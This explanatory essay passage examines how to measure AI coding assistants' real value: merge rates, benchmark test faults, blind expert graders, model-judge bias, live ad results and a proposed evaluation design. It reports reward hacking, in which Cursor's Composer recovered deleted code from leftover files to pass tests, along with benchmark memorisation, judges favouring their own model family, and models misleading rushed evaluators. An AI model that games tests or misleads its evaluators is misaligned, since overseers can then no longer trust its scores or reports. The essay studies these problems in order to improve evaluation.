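A steady merge rate is weak evidence if reviewers check less before they approve. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but like retention they reveal only the faults that someone notices. Pull requests that fixed bugs also increased in number faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

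Thin review also occurs outside this company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

### From code to use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed output further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may use AI privately. The table combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

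| Measure | Level after adoption | Whose decision it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | A developer keeps what the AI wrote |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | A developer saves the work |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | A developer proposes the changes to the project |
| Releases | 1.3 times | A project's developers publish a new version |
| Total use of new apps | No increase | Strangers decide what to install and use |

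The figure for use comes from a separate analysis of four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four.

A line of code counts as soon as the teammate keeps it, so line counts depend heavily on the teammate's judgement. A release usually requires more testing and often other people's agreement, and someone who downloads the app has probably never seen the AI's explanation of its code. The gain shrinks as the measures depend less on the teammate's judgement. This could mean developers keep a lot of code that isn't worth much, but the same pattern could appear even if the code is useful.

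### Bottlenecks, delay and demand

Code has to pass through human hands before anyone can use it. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, and estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between them, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

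$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. Start with both at 1, so that Y is also 1. Doubling the incoming code then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. More code hardly helps after that unless people can review more of it or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

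Other evidence supports this explanation. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted AI tools. They also found that the company produced more code, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

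Some of the missing gain may appear later. The company's developers took about nine months of AI use to double their output, and new apps need time to find users. Demand may not grow much, since faster development doesn't give people more time to use apps. App marketplaces also don't record the use of software that a company builds only for itself.

The share of new apps that fail to find a modest audience has risen, which suggests that many of the extra apps aren't very useful or are hard to discover, though Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Releases and downloads are therefore a better measure of how much the public gained than lines of code, but they can be a worse measure of how good an assistant is, because a shortage of reviewers or customers can hide a real improvement.

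### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which doesn't depend on employees' estimates. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses internal records, including Slack messages, to place the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI collaborates under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4.

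Anthropic's models made these ratings, so the index is circular in a different way. The rater and the AI being rated come from the same company and may miss the same problems, such as a flaw in an experiment that both treat as finished. Wilmers and colleagues mention that agents take part in Anthropic's Slack chats, so some of the records may also be Claude's own account of what it did.

At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, and a rater who read the scale slightly more generously could move much of it to AL4. Unless the same model rated both months by the same rules, part of the rise from under 1% to 26% could reflect a change in how the work was rated. The rise probably also reflects a real change in how people work, but the exact size of that change is uncertain.

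The index also measures only who led the work, without assessing its quality. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AIs because having AIs changes what work a company does. Suppose staff lead 74 projects, and Claude then starts 26 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, although the staff are doing as much as before.

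Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People who know the projects could check the model's ratings by rating a sample of the work without seeing how the model rated it. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could do this, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to data comparable to what employees have.

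### What surveys do well

Surveys can track change in a gain better than they can measure its size, if the questions stay the same. Suppose people report 1.5 times the true gain from AI every year. If the true gain rises from 1.2 times to 1.6 times, they will report 1.8 and then 2.4. Both reports are too high, but the increase of a third is correct. The comparison fails if the error changes, for instance because the AI has become more persuasive or the staff have read about METR's trial.

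METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure came from memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, since they may be less biased than the employees. But managers who judge by pull requests or AI-written status reports may not be much more independent.

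Surveys and interviews can also reveal problems that nobody thought to count. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about how 58 companies that use Claude were adapting. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. The companies are all Anthropic's customers, so they can't represent businesses in general, but a count of completed tasks wouldn't have shown how they had reorganised the work.

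Employees are also the best source on what the work is like. One person at Anthropic described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. A count of merged lines might not reveal this, because that person could have merged a record number that week.

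## Tests of the alternatives: ground truth and external graders

A company that doesn't want to rely on its programmers' opinions of their own work can run tests on the code, have someone else review it, or wait and see how it performs. An assistant can't improve any of these results just by reassuring the programmer. But tests contain mistakes, reviewers have their own tastes, and outcomes depend on things the team didn't control.

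### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time a standard test of how well AI agents write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the model's fix. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else.

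In the J model, scoring code by running tests takes persuasion out of the score, since the tests run the same way whatever the model writes about its code. The score can still be wrong if the tests are wrong. In 2024, OpenAI tried to prevent this by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many bad tests survived the review.

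The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a detail missing from the description. For example, one problem's tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

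The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems it didn't audit may include some with tests too weak to catch wrong code, a fault that is hard to find by auditing failures.

A model can pass an unfair test if it was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score on a 500-problem benchmark. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized a required setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorized about the benchmark, and all of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

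This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on public code and the test problems are drawn from the same kind of code. It is a form of causal Goodhart, since more exposure to these 12 projects raises the score without making the model better at other programming. Unfair tests make this worse by favouring a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out its own. In a centaur evaluation, they would also exaggerate the uplift, because a person working alone is unlikely to have memorised the fix.

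OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### Tests that accept unusable code

Tests can also pass code that a project's developers would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

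The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

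Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had passed code that was wrong.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review. In a human-AI team, the human could ask for revisions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. The study is therefore better evidence about what passing a test means than about how well human-AI teams perform.

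The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two organisations counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, and looked only at problems that were hard for its model. METR counted actual solutions that were good enough to merge, and its maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written code.

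A model trained on tests may also learn to pass them without doing the intended work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which an agent deleted a feature from a working program and Composer had to rebuild it. The reward depended on whether the program's tests passed. As Composer improved, it sometimes recovered information about the missing code from leftover files instead of working out the feature itself.

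The rebuilt features may have worked perfectly, so the tests may have measured the code correctly. But passing them was a poor measure of what the model had learned, because a customer who wants a new feature won't have the remains of an old one for the model to find. This is adversarial Goodhart in the broad sense that includes trained systems. Stricter tests of the finished code might not have revealed the workarounds, which Cursor found by using AI agents to monitor the training.

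### Blind expert graders

Most work doesn't come with a test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used blind grading by professionals instead. People with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, another expert in the same occupation received the request and background files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The models worked alone, but the same method could grade the output of a human-AI team.

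The graders take no part in the work, so nothing the AI says during it can influence them. Hiding the AI's identity from them is harder. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the writing unchanged, and some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

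Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what this could mean, suppose there are no ties, one piece of work really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a *q* of about 82%. Under these assumptions, a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so hiring more graders is a good way to reduce regressional Goodhart. It doesn't help with mistakes that all the graders share, such as preferring a good-looking report with a wrong total.

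Appearance clearly mattered to the graders. They judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human expert's, which was the best overall result. Claude did particularly well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Layout is part of a presentation's quality, so the graders weren't wrong to reward it. But they can see an ugly slide at once and may need an hour to find a wrong figure, so a developer who optimised for these rankings would have more reason to fix the slide.

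A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Win rate alone would place an assistant that loses ten tasks narrowly below one that loses nine but recommends fraud in one of them.

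Expert graders are expensive. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at typical wages, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task. The study used nine comparisons for each task and model. If each comparison took 109 minutes, grading 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, although graders probably work faster once they know a task. Rushing them to save money would risk wrong grades, since Wen and colleagues' trained models misled evaluators who had only a few minutes.

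### Sandwiching

Expert graders can also show how inaccurate a less expert teammate's judgement is. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called *sandwiching*. People without expertise work with a model that knows more about the subject than they do, and experts who took no part then grade the result. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups.

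For example, people with no medical training might use a model to answer questions about symptoms, and doctors would mark their answers. The participants have to get good answers out of the model without asking a doctor. If they are sure of 90% of their answers and the doctors mark 60% as right, the circular score, which is based on the participants' own judgement, is 30 percentage points too high.

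In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors tried a simple version, using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. When they could talk to an unreliable model, they did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided, so they weren't just approving whatever it said.

Sandwiching only works while some experts still know more than the model, or while researchers can find the right answer another way. It is also better for checking a training method than for supplying the training signal. If a developer trained a model on the doctors' marks, training would then reward the model for persuading the doctors.

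### Model judges

Expert graders are expensive, so many researchers have a language model compare the pieces of work instead. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with each other, but they still recommend human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used general-purpose models as judges on GDPval tasks, and three of them agreed with each other between 72% and 77% of the time, slightly more often than the human experts did. However, like the persuadable raters in the J model, the judges may agree because they share preferences.

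Model judges tend to prefer long answers, which is a well-known weakness. But long answers are sometimes better, so this preference isn't necessarily bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of model judges in several languages, therefore compares how often each judge and human raters prefer the longer answer. If people choose it 55% of the time and a judge chooses it 65% of the time, the judge's bias is ten percentage points.

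*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on the paper's measure before correction. Style bias could disadvantage models that use less formatting.

Judges may also favour models related to themselves, which matters to a company that uses one vendor's models as both assistant and judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of freely available models. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. When a judge's own family was in the pair, that family's answers came from a different model than the judge.

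A fair test has to separate favouritism from quality. The table shows the average support that two of the families, Qwen and Yi, received. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a verdict that changed with the order as 0.5.

| Support for | From its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Yi's answers | 0.497 | 0.421 |

The Yi judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points, as much as the Qwen judge did. It gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other judges gave them only 0.421. Yi's answers were the weakest, so this advantage brought their score close to the 0.501 average that the Yi judge gave the other families. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on a sample of the answers, the effect in that sample didn't shrink.

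The cause may be familiarity. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The order of the answers also affected these judges, and 55% of their verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Random picks would change only half the time, so these judges were systematically favouring a position.

The models in this study are old, and the results don't hold for every judge. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured related models by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge scored its related models 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* found some favouritism for most pairs of related models. A company should therefore measure its own judge's bias, because a few points can decide a close contest. On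 one leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues examined, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.1 points.

When a company trains a model using a model judge, the trained model produces more of whatever the judge overrates. Longer answers and more bullet points, for example, are easy to see, but predictable phrasing is harder to notice, and a human customer may gain nothing from it.

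### Live results

Some work can be judged by its results in use. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human ratings, model ratings and real results for the same advertisements. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o, and gave each team 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the agent's, answered the same questions.

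The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for ads by human-AI teams than for ads by two people.

| Question | Human raters | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the text? | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| How good is the image? | −0.14 | No detectable difference |
| How likely are you to click? | No detectable difference | +0.07 |

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did not detectably differ in click rate, cost per click or the time visitors spent reading the report. The estimated click rate for human-AI teams was 1% lower, with a margin of error from about 6% lower to 4% higher.

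The human raters were therefore right that neither kind of team would get noticeably more clicks. But GPT-4o-mini gave slightly higher scores to the teams that had worked with a related model. The difference was only 0.07 points, and the experiment can't show that favouritism caused it. A real advantage that small might also have gone undetected in the click data.

The human raters did less well on individual ads. Their answers about clicking didn't help to predict real clicks once Ju and Aral controlled for the ratings of text and image. Ratings of the text were more useful, and each extra point was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher. People may be better at judging whether a sentence is clear than at predicting their own behaviour. The raters put their likelihood of clicking near the middle of the scale, but the ads on X got about one click for every 650 appearances.

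Live results have problems too. The average ad received fewer than four clicks, so luck largely decided which ad did best, and a company that trusted the winner's click rate would be making the regressional mistake. X's software also influenced who saw each ad. Clicks also weren't the think tank's ultimate goal. An ad that promised a scandal would probably have got more clicks but disappointed the people who opened the report, so it helped that Ju and Aral also measured reading time.

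A single result also doesn't show what caused it. Ju and Aral argue that the AI's better text increased clicks by about 1%, but that this gain didn't show in the overall comparison. Their calculation assumes that better text causes more clicks, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the text separately to test it. Without the ratings, though, they would have had little reason to suspect that the two kinds of team had different strengths.

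Software also produces useful results once it is in use, such as crashes and complaints. But the programmer's insecure lookup function might run for years without any, and then cause a very expensive failure.

### The case for the user as judge

All of these methods replace the user's idea of quality with something else, even though users know things about the job that no outsider does. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 322 real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job based on its advertisement, and marked the AI's work against them. They couldn't see the messages between the client and the original freelancer, which were withheld to protect privacy, so they wouldn't have known if a client had asked for something less like a brochure.

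External graders also tend to reward what is easy to check. One Upwork advertisement asked for six advantages and three disadvantages, each in under 42 characters. A grader can check these requirements in a minute, but a list can meet them all and still be useless to its readers. Unfair coding tests have the same weakness, because checking for a function's name is much easier than recognising every correct solution.

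Benchmarks with detailed instructions can remove the part of the job where the user matters most. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A human teammate could have supplied that context, and an outside grader who saw only the written request might not notice how well the team had used it.

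Finally, satisfaction is sometimes the only goal, as it was with the birthday poem. The experts also don't always agree, so it isn't obvious whose opinion should overrule the user's.

These are strong arguments for letting users decide what they want, but users can't always tell whether they got it. A person who uses AI to fill in a tax return wants to pay what she owes and no more, but she can't tell from a confident summary whether the return achieves that. How much a user's verdict should count depends on the task, and often on which part of the task.

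| Task | What the user should judge | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| A wedding speech | Whether it sounds like the speaker and suits the couple | Very little, perhaps names and dates |
| An advertisement | Whether it fits the company's image | Whether customers respond |
| A translation into a language the user can't read | The tone they want | Whether the translation is accurate |
| A tax return | Whether the facts about their own life are right | The law and the sums |
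| Software | Which features matter and how pleasant it is to use | Correctness, security and ease of maintenance |

An outside grader can also consider the user's wishes if the user lists them before the session. People often discover what they want by looking at drafts, so they must be able to change the list, and the company should record when they do. A programmer who crosses out "check all inputs" after an hour with the assistant may have learned something about the job, or he may have drifted towards the assistant's habits, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators drifted towards the suggested labels.

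For matters of taste, users can be their own blind graders. A week after the session, the company could show them two versions without the assistants' comments and ask which they prefer. Users would still know what they wanted, and the conversation would influence them much less, though any lasting change in their standards would remain.

### A design for a coding team

Suppose a company wants to choose between two coding assistants, A and B. It compares them with each other rather than with unaided work because METR's second trial showed how reluctant programmers can be to work without AI. The programmers describe 800 jobs before they know which assistant they will use, and the company then randomly assigns 400 jobs to each assistant. A programmer works on a job for up to four hours, stopping earlier if she thinks it is finished. She then hands in the code and records whether she believes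 it is correct.

A clock measures how long each job takes, including waiting for the assistant and reading its output. The company has to decide in advance how to count the time when the human teammate does something else while an agent runs.

Before the work starts, a colleague writes hidden tests from the job description, without help from either assistant. The tests include the kind of hostile input that would have exposed the lookup function. A second colleague removes any test that requires something the description doesn't mention.

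A reviewer then reads the code and the job description, but not the assistant's name or summary. The reviewer also guesses which assistant the programmer used, and if the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed. As METR did, the company mixes in some human-written code it has already accepted, to see how strict the reviewer is. It can also add code with known faults to see how many the reviewer misses.

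The programmer rates how pleasant and how tiring the session was. Nobody converts these ratings into a score for the code or averages them with the other results. The following invented numbers show what the company might find.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per job | 90 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Jobs that pass the hidden tests | 82% | 88% |
| Jobs that the blind reviewer accepts | 70% | 74% |
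| Average rating of the session | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Over 100 jobs, assistant A saves 1,000 minutes compared with B but leaves six more jobs that fail the tests. On these two measures, B is the better choice if fixing a failed job takes more than about 167 minutes. A combined score would have hidden this trade-off in the company's choice of weights. The ratings still matter, because programmers may avoid an assistant they dislike.

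The company also needs to know how often its programmers approve wrong work. Suppose they believed that 360 of assistant A's 400 jobs were correct and 40 weren't. Experienced engineers with plenty of time audit a random 60 of the 360 and a random 20 of the 40. They find mistakes in 9 of the 60 approved jobs, or 15%, and in 14 of the 20 rejected ones, or 70%. The estimated number of wrong jobs is then 0.15 × 360 = 54 among the approved and 0.70 × 40 = 28 among the rejected. The programmers' false positive rate, the share of wrong work that they called right, is

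$$\frac{54}{54 + 28} \approx 66\%$$

When the code was wrong, the programmers approved it two times out of three, yet only 15% of the approved jobs were wrong, because most of the work was fine. The company could calculate the two-thirds rate only by auditing some rejected jobs as well.

Sixty jobs is a small sample, so the true share of mistakes among the approved jobs could plausibly be from 8% to 26%. Even if the figure for rejected jobs were exact, that range would put the false positive rate between about a half and three quarters. If the same audit found 3 mistakes instead of 9 among assistant B's approved jobs, the difference could still be luck. Auditing 80 jobs for each assistant would take about 290 hours in total if each job took as long as a GDPval review, so the company may prefer to start with fewer jobs and audit more only if the decision is close.

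The audited jobs must be a random sample, because auditing only suspicious work would make the programmers look worse than they are. The company should also keep the hidden tests and audit results away from the vendors. If a vendor trains its assistant on them, the company will need new tests and a new audit before it can trust the next comparison.
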